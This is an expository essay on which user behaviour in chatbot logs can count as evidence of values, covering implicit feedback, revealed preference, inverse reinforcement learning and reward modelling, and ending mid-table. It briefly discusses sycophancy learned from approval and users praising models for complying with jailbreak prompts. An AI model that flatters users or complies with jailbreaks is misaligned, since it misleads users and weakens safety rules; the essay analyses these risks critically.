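# Which human behavior should count as evidence of values when AI learns from interaction logs

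## What interaction logs record and what they could be evidence of

An interaction log is a record of what a system showed people and what they did in response. For an AI assistant, the log includes the messages on both sides, clicks such as a thumbs-up or a press of the copy button, and the time the person left. Developers increasingly train their systems on these logs, which are plentiful and come from people doing their own tasks. But people sometimes do things they do not value and would not approve of if they stopped to think. Anyone who trains on a log therefore has to decide which behavior in it to treat as evidence of what people value.

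People's reasons for using a chatbot matter when interpreting the logs, because a complaint from someone testing the chatbot can look identical to one from someone trying to finish a letter. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. People in LMSYS-Chat-1M were visiting a site for comparing chatbots, and many of their prompts are tests or odd cases. People in WildChat got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and they mostly brought everyday tasks.

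### One conversation, record by record

In an invented conversation, a woman writes to an assistant late one evening that she and her partner have quarreled over how often his parents visit. She asks whether she was wrong to lose her temper and asks for help writing to him. The assistant replies that her anger was understandable and drafts a message. She asks for something shorter, presses the button for a new version, copies the result, changes a sentence and gives a thumbs-up. She then closes the window and returns two days later.

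The log records the words of her prompt and when she typed them. The prompt is the closest thing in the log to a statement of what she wants. A developer who treats it as her aim has to assume that she wrote what she meant and asked for what would help. She may want to make peace or to win.

The assistant's reply isn't her behavior, but it belongs in the evidence because everything she does next is a response to it. She can choose only among the things the assistant offered. If it never suggested that her partner had a point, a developer can learn nothing from her lack of interest in that idea.

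She then asks for something shorter. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversation so far, the reply and the user's next message as its basic unit of data. Her message shows directly that she wanted a shorter version, but it counts against the reply only if we assume she was correcting a fault. People also ask for changes because seeing a draft has given them a new idea. The labeling scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates praise and criticism from requests to redo, continue or clarify, and has another tag for messages that carry no feedback.

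When a user presses the regenerate button, the log records that they asked for another version. This is usually interpreted as dissatisfaction, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* includes that interpretation in its label, which covers requests to redo an "unsatisfactory" output. But some people press the button to have two drafts to choose from, and the press alone doesn't give a reason, as a typed request often does.

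The log shows that the user copied the text to her clipboard, but not whether she then sent it to her partner or to a friend with a rude comment about it. Copying looks like approval because it usually comes before use.

If a user edits the assistant's draft inside the product, the log can record exactly what she changed, such as deleting the sentence saying she had every right to be angry. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses edits as preference, supervision and reward. Her version can be treated as preferred to the assistant's, it can serve as a model answer to copy, and the draft can get a higher score if she edits it lightly than if she edits it heavily. All three uses assume that she approves of the words she left alone, but she may have stopped reading before she reached them.

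The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgment that a user gives deliberately, but it does not show what she was judging. She may have liked the wording, or liked having someone on her side. Few people press the button, and *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that real users are often reluctant to give explicit feedback. Praise also does not always mean that a reply was good. Liu and colleagues read through messages that had drawn positive feedback and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests.

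The hardest record to interpret is a user's departure. She may have got what she needed, given up or gone to bed. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from its users on the job, and uses a classifier to check first whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, moving on without comment and thanking the assistant for its effort don't qualify. Leaving such cases out avoids guessing what they mean, but it changes whose behavior counts. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with roughly 20,000 WildChat conversations, about 6,000 of which consisted of one prompt and one reply. Their method needs a next message from the user, so these conversations were excluded and the model learned only from people who wrote back.

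Her return adds to engagement, the measured use of a product (clicks, messages sent, time spent, days active). Companies like users to return, and a person who comes back may well have found the help useful. She may also have come back because the message made the quarrel worse. A count of active days can't distinguish between these explanations, though her new prompt might.

### Four uses of human conduct

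Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the behavior in its data. In the quarrel conversation, the obvious thing to imitate is the edited message, since she wrote part of it and chose to keep the rest. The system also learns any bad habits in the data, so the result depends heavily on whose behavior the developer picks. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 paper supplies the list of alignment targets below, similarly argues that a system could learn good conduct from a moral expert, but that someone would first have to say who the expert is.

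A developer can also turn reactions into a reward, the numerical score that a system learns by trial and error to raise. The direct way is to ask users for a rating after each turn or at the end of the conversation. Few users respond, so developers look to implicit feedback, which is behavior they interpret as a judgment although the user did not offer it as one, such as rephrasing a request, copying an answer or leaving. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not use a separate score. They show the model the user's next message and check how the probability of each word in its original reply changes. If a user demands YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less probable given the complaint, and training then makes the model less likely to produce them.

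Training on the 14,000 conversations that had a follow-up raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of reply quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. These modest gains show that follow-ups carry usable information, but not that the people in the conversations would approve of the new replies. The paper's argument that the method raises the user's hidden reward holds only under idealized assumptions about how users respond.

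Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goals that would explain a person's behavior. To show how this differs from imitation, Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not put his children through university. A system that imitated him would take bribes, but Russell expects that one that inferred his goals would learn how much he wants his children to have an education and look for ways to help that hurt nobody. The inference depends on assumptions about how people's goals lead to their actions, and wrong assumptions can lead to absurd results. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines a machine that watches a chess player blunder and lose. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, it may conclude that the player preferred to lose.

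Rater feedback comes from outside the log. Developers recruit raters to judge outputs under written instructions, often by ranking two or more replies to the same prompt. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes such rankings among the standard ways of training on preferences. Developers commonly use them to build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs while the main one trains. A rater can check facts and take more care than a tired user, but a rater who reads the quarrel conversation is judging advice about someone else's partner.

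### Preference, value and endorsement

A preference is a ranking of options. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is the ranking the person reports when asked. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that preferences, often called "reward" or "utility", dominate both the theory and the practice of alignment.

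"Value" is harder to define. In economics and AI it often means only how desirable something is, and Russell avoids the plural "values" because readers associate it with morality. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives a workable definition of the everyday sense, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and don't hold only as a means to something else. If the woman cut the sentence about her right to be angry because she thought it unfair, fairness was her criterion. The edit would look the same if she had cut the sentence to save space, but then she would not have been acting on that value.

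A choice can mislead an observer about a person's values even when the person makes no mistake. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two people, Nate and Kate, planning dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as much as a mediocre one that does, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one, so trying for it has the higher expected value. Nate tries his luck, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she cares more about avoiding a failed evening. An observer who saw only the bookings might conclude that Kate likes the mediocre restaurant more. It may be right to count her caution as one of her values and say that she values reliability, but an observer couldn't learn that from the booking alone.

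Endorsement is a person's approval of a choice or outcome when informed and given time to consider it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order desires, to do or not do something, from second-order desires, to have or not have certain desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving, and he feels that a force other than his own makes him take it. Frankfurt compares him with an addict who does not care which of his desires wins. Both men take the drug, so a log of their behavior would have the same entry for each.

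Frankfurt was writing about free will. Endorsement as used here also requires information and time, and people can endorse outcomes as well as desires. Still, milder versions of the addict's situation occur in ordinary life. Someone who goes back to an assistant every night to hear that she was right may wish she did not want to hear it.

### What a system could aim at

These distinctions matter because a developer has to choose what the system should match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six candidates:

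- **Instructions:** the system does what the person tells it to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** it does what the person means by the instruction.
- **Revealed preferences:** it does what the person's behavior suggests they prefer.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what the person would want if rational and informed.
- **Interests or well-being:** it does what is objectively best for the person.
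- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

In the quarrel conversation, the items on this list can call for different replies. She instructed the assistant to write a message, and she presumably meant one that would not make matters worse. She copied the reply that took her side and gave it a thumbs-up, which suggests she preferred it. She might have wanted a different reply if she had known how her partner saw the evening. He appears in the log only as she describes him, and the last item on the list gives the clearest reason to consider him.

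Logs are a natural source of revealed preferences, which Gabriel criticizes as a guide to values. People want things that harm them, through causes such as ignorance or addiction, and they have wishes about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had little may also have learned not to want more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this concern to online behavior: a click on a link may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Gabriel concludes more broadly that studying what people do is not enough to work out what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

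Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that the machine should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell's reason for relying on behavior is that a preference that affected no choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless.

The two positions are closer than they look. By a preference, Russell means the choice a person would make after watching two detailed films of the lives they might lead, which is closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to a thumbs-up. *If We Succeed* also defines behavior broadly, to include inaction, commands, requests, permissions and the things people build. By that definition, answering a survey is behavior too. So a developer can accept Russell's principle and still not know which behavior to rely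 on when two kinds conflict. A log makes this harder because it records only the choices people actually made among the replies the system showed them.

### An invented log

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate that conflict. Ten thousand people ask an assistant about a quarrel with a partner. A random 5,000 get a reply that agrees with their side of the story, and the other 5,000 get one that questions it. A week later, the developer asks 200 people from each group whether this was the help they wanted to have had.

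| | Agreeing reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who got it | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs up | 180 | 70 |
| Thumbs down | 20 | 30 |
| Continued the conversation | 60% | 45% |
| Said yes a week later (200 asked per group) | 48% | 66% |

Replies that agreed with the user got 90% approval in the thumbs ratings, compared with 70% for the other replies, but only 300 of the 10,000 people rated anything. More people also continued the conversation after a reply that agreed with them, 3,000 compared with 2,250. This measure covers everyone, but some people may have continued because the reply missed the point. A system that learned from either record would agree more often. That might be sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Agreeing might also be right in many cases, since the log doesn't show who was at fault in the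 quarrels.

A week later the order reverses, with 132 people saying yes to the questioning reply and 96 to the agreeing one. These figures come closest to measuring endorsement, because people have had time to think and have seen some of what followed. But they are stated preferences from a small share of users, some of whom may have given the answer that sounded more mature. They also don't prove that the comfort people took from the agreeing reply on the night was worthless to them.

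## Reading users' reactions in conversation logs

In the invented log, 300 of the 10,000 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 5,250 wrote another message. Researchers who want to learn from conversations therefore mostly start with these follow-up messages. They have to decide what they can infer from each message about the reply before it, and turn that judgment into a form a model can train on.

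### From a conversation to a label

The first step is to split each conversation into overlapping pieces, each containing the conversation so far, the AI's reply and the user's next message. A conversation in which the user reacts to four replies yields four pieces. Kleine Buening and colleagues got about 50,000 pieces from 14,000 conversations.

Most methods then label the user's next message, usually with a language model. Liu and colleagues use six labels. One is for praise, one is for messages with no feedback, and four are for complaints, in which the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and corrects it, or asks for something the reply left out. They labeled 109 conversations by hand and agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched their labels on only 49% of messages.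 Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, gave a simpler version of the task to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They checked 200 cases by hand and found most of its positive and negative labels correct.

Studies of WildChat disagree about how much feedback its logs contain. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-ups as about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that, excluding opening requests, about 36% of messages retried a request with some new feedback, 7% repeated it unchanged, 2% were praise and 55% asked for something new. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labeled. Sampling explains some of the difference, but the definitions probably explain more. Jin and colleagues count refining a prompt as feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues call a message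 neutral unless the evidence is strong.

The schemes also differ on whether a request for more detail is positive or negative. Jin and colleagues give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction, and under Liu and colleagues' labels it would also be a complaint. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive, because the user is still involved. Suppose the woman in the quarrel conversation had asked the assistant to say more about how her partner might see things. She could have been annoyed that the reply skipped this, or interested in what it did say. A developer who adopts one of these schemes gives every such message the same reading.

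Peng and colleagues also relabel a neutral message as positive if a similar message within two turns of it contained positive feedback. This added 12,310 positive labels. They support this rule with a check of 20 cases, of which 18 fitted.

A message's position in the conversation also matters. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn are retries with feedback. Assistants may do worse in long conversations, but most people who got what they wanted have also left by then, so those still writing are more likely to have a problem.

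### Learning from praise and complaint

The simplest way to use the labels is to make praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely. Liu and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, with mixed results. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna's score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral's score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on MT-Bench and barely changed on WildBench.

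One problem is that users sometimes praise improper replies, as mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity and found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than the rest. In the LMSYS data, these prompts also got the lowest marks for quality. Many were jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts designed to make a model drop its safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to continue, so a system that learned from this praise would learn to comply with such attempts.

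Peng and colleagues instead use the reactions to train a small reward model. They drop the neutral messages, which leaves about 186,000 examples, and grade the rest from 1 (the user rejects the reply) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). The model predicts the probability that a reply will be graded above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reply's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

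The larger of their two reward models picked the right answer 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style and length can mislead a judge about which answer is correct. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. So reactions from ordinary users can support a respectable reward model without hired raters comparing replies.

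But users also complain when a model rightly refuses them. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they retrained the smaller reward model without these corrections, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test items where refusing was the right response, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on items where a harmless prompt deserved a helpful answer. Without the corrections, the model mostly preferred the helpful answer whether or not the request was acceptable. The distinction between the two cases came from gpt-oss-120b's judgment about what an assistant should refuse, not from users' reactions.

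### Using what the complaint says

Classifying a complaint as "negative" loses most of what it says, such as that a chart needs a label on its vertical axis. Liu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o-mini to write new replies, some from the original request alone and some from the request and the complaint together, and trained the two small models on them. The results with WildChat data were as follows (higher scores are better on both tests):

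| Replies used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

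Giving GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state what they want in their requests, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow stated ones less closely. They also had a reward model compare the new replies directly. Even when given the complaint, it favored the reply written with the complaint only 48% of the time.

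In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that users' complaints are useful and that evaluation with automated judges obscures their value. They first damaged good answers on purpose. In one example, they removed the condition from a command that deletes inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. A model then tried to improve each damaged answer, with or without a comment explaining how to fix it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of them without the comment and 96% with it. In a smaller sample, a comment saying only that something was wrong still raised the rate by about three points. With 1,000 real complaints from conversation logs, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 26% to 53%.

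Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. For real complaints where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a good judge should always have chosen that revision. The judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% of the time for Qwen's. In a further test on the damaged answers, a model judged less accurately on problems it could not fix without help. Judges also seemed to favor changes of style over repairs.

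The damaged answers are good evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each one. The real complaints are weaker evidence, because a model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and having read the complaint gives a reviser an obvious advantage on that test. Human annotators agreed poorly with those decisions (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers). The study also only revised answers and didn't train a model. A judge that overlooks repairs could well explain Liu and colleagues' 48%, but it is harder to see how it explains Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, where the questions are new and contain nothing to repair.

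Before they started, Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside about half of the real complaints because a model judged that these would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. We can learn a good deal from that complaint about what one person wants, but very little about pasta recipes in general.

Jin and colleagues try to keep this personal information. A language model summarizes each user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, which might record that the user likes numbers and concrete evidence. When the user complains, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrites its reply to address the complaint. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, given the request and the persona. When there is no complaint, the model writes 64 candidate replies, and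 a reward model with access to the persona picks the best and the worst.

They tested the result on new conversations from WildChat, with OpenAI's o3 judging whether the user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original one. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training. Training on fresh replies written without the complaint raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used the complaint raised it to 52.0%, so the users' complaints account for about 6 of the nearly 20 points gained. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

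Two features of the study limit what it shows about learning from users. The gain depended heavily on filtering, which included discarding any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original reply. Jin and colleagues report a gain of only 2.5 points on this test without filtering. Because the reward model was a conventional one, judgments from outside the log decided which complaints the system learned from. The researchers also kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant replies around them, to avoid training it on ChatGPT's text. The training data therefore pairs users' complaints with replies they never saw. Many complaints will still fit, since small models make similar mistakes, but some will not. The paper also reports better scores on math and science tests, but the feedback there came from simulated users who pointed out known errors.

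### Self-distillation from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses self-distillation, which means training a model on its own better-informed predictions. It needs no labels or rewrites because a model can often identify what was wrong with a reply once it has read the user's reaction.

The method works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. It compares each token's probability with and without the user's next message in the prompt, where an instruction tells the model to use that message as a guide. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

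signal = log [ p(token | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) ÷ p(token | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

A positive signal makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In the YES-or-NO example, the full reply was "YES, water is wet". Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05 (these figures are invented). The signals are then about +0.4 for "YES" and −2.3 for "water". Training on them keeps the answer and discourages the padding, whereas a single negative score for the whole reply would discourage both.

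An irrelevant message does little harm. If a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signals are close to zero. However, a change of subject sometimes produces a small positive signal.

The choice of conversations still matters. Qwen3-8B's modest gains came from WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval were only about half as large, and the model's score on hard math and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more from the selected conversations on AlpacaEval 2.0, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but it also got slightly worse at math and coding. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies lowered its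 AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those replies.

The paper's argument about the user's hidden reward, a number for how good a reply is for her, needs two idealized assumptions. The first is that users are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better options more often and make serious errors less often. In this case, the chance that a user sends a particular message next grows exponentially with the reward it brings her. The second is that the model updates like an ideal statistician, so reading her message shifts its probabilities toward replies that would have made that message likely. The average signal for a whole reply is then r − log Z, where r is the user's average reward from the reply and Z is the average of e^reward over the messages she might send, as predicted before the reply is known.

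Since Z depends on the reply, raising this quantity doesn't necessarily raise r. Suppose a reply is worth 5 to the user whatever she writes next. Then log Z is also 5 and the signal is zero, the same as for a reply that is always worth 1. Even under the paper's assumptions, the signal measures how much a reply changes what the user is likely to say, and a reply can do that without being good for her. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model stylized and present the result as an interpretation, which seems the right way to take it.

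Users can also be wrong. If a user insists that a correct answer is mistaken and the model accepts the objection when it rereads the conversation, training makes the correct answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

### Mouse movements and gaze

People react to a reply before they type anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid crowd workers to ask chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The workers often saw two replies side by side and chose the one they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

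In a test of 695 comparisons, models that had only the text of the question and replies predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used features such as how far the worker had read, and for how long, reached 64%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test comparisons. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%.

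Mouse data was more informative than gaze data, particularly for long replies, which people have to scroll through. Workers tended to read further into the reply they later chose. But they were reading to compare replies, and the task required them to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Someone at home may linger over a paragraph because it is confusing or because she is upset. The workers had also agreed to be recorded, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track people without their consent.

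### People who leave no reaction

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This low response rate would do little harm if the users who responded were typical of the rest, but researchers can't tell from a log whether they are.

In the invented log, 5,000 people got the agreeing reply, and 180 of them gave it a thumbs-up and 20 a thumbs-down. Assume that satisfied people only ever press the first button and dissatisfied people only the second. These two accounts of the 5,000 then fit the record equally well:

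| | Satisfied people | Thumbs up | Dissatisfied people | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% are satisfied, and everyone rates at 4% | 4,500 | 180 | 500 | 20 |
| 60% are satisfied; they rate at 6% and the others at 1% | 3,000 | 180 | 2,000 | 20 |

The number of satisfied people could be anywhere from 180 to 4,980, depending on how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond. More data of the same kind would not help, since a log ten times the size would have 1,800 thumbs up and 200 down and the same range of explanations. The developer needs to learn who responds, for instance by asking a random sample of the people who pressed nothing and getting most of them to answer.

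Methods that learn from typed messages also cannot show what silent users thought. Peng and colleagues leave out neutral reactions, and Kleine Buening and colleagues can use only replies that the user followed with another message. Where a reaction is missing, Jin and colleagues use a reward model to estimate what the user would have liked.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to model missing feedback directly in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They illustrate their method, ImplicitRM, with copying. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy a good reply in casual conversation, so not copying means different things in the two cases. ImplicitRM uses the prompt and the reply to estimate the probability that the user liked the reply and the probability that she is disposed to act on her opinion. This gives four groups of users,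 and only those who like the reply and are disposed to act leave a copy in the log.

Suppose the method puts the chance that she liked a reply at 60% and the chance that she is disposed to act at 30%. The chance of a copy is then 18%. The other 82% is made up of a 42% chance that she liked the reply but wasn't disposed to act, a 12% chance that she disliked it but was disposed to act, and a 28% chance that she disliked it and wasn't disposed to act. If no copy appears, the chance that she liked the reply is therefore 42 out of 82, or about 51%. ImplicitRM trains on that 51%, whereas a cruder method would count the missing copy as a dislike. ImplicitRM then re-estimates both probabilities and repeats the process.

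Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of what users like if the group probabilities are correct. They also assume that a copy always means approval and that, for a given prompt and reply, whether a user acts does not depend on whether she liked the reply. The second account of the thumbs breaks this kind of assumption, because satisfied people in that account rate six times as often as the others.

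A more basic difficulty is that the log determines only the product of how often users like a response and how often they copy one they like. A copy rate of 18% fits 60% liking and 30% copying, but also 30% and 60%, or 90% and 20%. Estimators can separate the two rates only through built-in restrictions, and we cannot confirm from the log that those restrictions are right.

The tests are encouraging but inconclusive. Wang and colleagues took three collections of rated replies and hid many of the ratings to simulate users who don't react. On one collection, HelpSteer, a method that treated every missing reaction as a dislike explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 31%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, the figures were 55% and 79%. The simulated users were more likely to react to replies they liked, so ImplicitRM tolerated at least one breach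 of its assumptions. But they copied only replies they approved of, and the tests didn't include silence from real users.

### Whether the assistant met the request

The misleading reactions in these logs accurately show whether the assistant did what the user asked. The user who praises a model for answering a jailbreak prompt got what he asked for, and the user who complains about a correct refusal did not. These reactions mislead developers who treat them as evidence of whether the assistant should have complied.

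Users' reactions are most useful when the request is specific. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, self-distillation lowers the probability of "Hey" and "Quick" and leaves most other words alone. Peng and colleagues' reward model showed its clearest advantage in picking correct answers over ones with misleading style or length, and people trying to get something done tend to object when an answer fails them.

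In the quarrel conversation, the user's request for a shorter draft is good evidence that the first was too long for her. If she asks for no further cuts, the next draft was probably short enough. A developer could reasonably train on this evidence. But her reactions that evening aren't evidence of whether the message did any good, because she typed or pressed everything before her partner had read it.

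## Inferring values from choices, and why choices alone leave them open

Users' reactions can show whether a reply met a request, but to learn what people value, a developer has to infer their aims from their actions. Economists tried this long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers now use the same approach and face the same difficulties.

### Revealed preference

In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by assuming that people maximize utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe directly. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper who can afford either bundle A or bundle B buys A, she reveals that she prefers A to B.

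This makes sense only if her choices are consistent. Samuelson's test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases that passes a related test maximizes some utility function. A consistent shopper therefore always looks as if she is pursuing something, though it may not be what she values.

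Two choices are enough to violate the axiom. Suppose an assistant offers the woman in the quarrel conversation a gentle message and a firm one, and she takes the gentle one. The next evening it offers the same two and a furious one, and she takes the firm one. She has chosen gentle over firm and firm over gentle. Her preferences may have changed overnight, or she may have no stable ranking of the messages, or she may have followed a rule both times against sending the harshest message on offer.

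The economist Amartya Sen raised objections of this kind in papers from 1973 onward. One of his examples is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. The guest wants an apple and also wants to behave decently. Sen called acting on a principle or duty, even when it leaves the person worse off, "commitment". A choice made from commitment is poor evidence of what would benefit the chooser.

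Choices also depend on beliefs. If the woman picks the firm message because she wrongly thinks her partner broke a promise, her choice doesn't show that she wants to be firm with a man who kept his word. The theory also assumes that her preferences stay the same from one choice to the next and that the observer knows which options she turned down.

### Choices with errors

One careless purchase breaks Samuelson's axiom, so AI researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational. Kleine Buening and colleagues made this assumption about users' next messages. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the standard formula, which in its simplest form is:

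P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person picks better options. If three drafts are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her and β is 1, she picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If β is 3, she picks the best one 95% of the time, and if β is 0 she picks at random.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing we know only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula then assumes as little else as possible about how she chooses, and a wider margin means a lower β. That is a good reason to use it when we know nothing else about her, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

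With only two options, the formula reduces to this:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Developers use it to train reward models. When a rater prefers reply A to reply B, training adjusts the two scores so that the formula gives A a higher probability, usually with β set to 1. A one-point gap then means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a two-point gap means 88%. With β fixed at 1, the scores reflect the raters' real β as well as how good they found the replies, so a small gap can mean that two replies were nearly as good as each other or that the raters were careless.

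### Inferring goals from sequences of actions

Much behavior makes sense only as part of a sequence. The woman asks for a shorter draft because it leads to a message she can send, not because she enjoys asking. IRL therefore treats a person's behavior as a policy, a rule that gives her action in each situation, and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow, discounted for each step of delay.

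Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms in 2000. They assumed that the person behaves optimally and searched for reward functions that would make her behavior optimal. Many reward functions always fit, including one that gives zero to everything, since it makes every policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that early algorithms chose the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Nothing in the person's behavior supports this rule over another way of choosing.

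Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops the assumption of perfect behavior. It spreads probability as evenly as possible across sequences of actions while matching averages in the data, such as how often people ask for a shorter draft. The result is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole sequences, so a sequence becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of model explains human behavior better than strict optimality on various data sets. However, it treats errors as random, so its reward estimates will be wrong when people repeatedly err in the same direction.

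### Which options the person had

The Boltzmann formula requires a set of options. Jeon and colleagues use the formula to interpret very different kinds of behavior, in a scheme they call reward-rational choice. For each kind, the observer has to specify the person's options and what each would have meant for the system's behavior. Someone comparing two robot movements chooses between those two, and someone demonstrating a task chooses from every way of doing it. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside chooses from every push they could have given, each representing a different path. Someone who switches the robot off chooses between stopping it and letting it carry on.

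Their examples come from robotics, but the scheme also fits an interaction log:

| What the user did | Options she may have chosen from | What the choice then suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one of two replies | The two replies | That reply was better for her than the other |
| Asked for something shorter | Everything else she might have asked for | Length bothered her more than content |
| Edited the draft | Every edit she could have made, including none | Her version was better than the draft and the other edits |
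| Stopped the reply halfway | Stopping it or letting it finish | The rest wasn't worth waiting for |
| Pressed thumbs-down | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply was worse than she expected |

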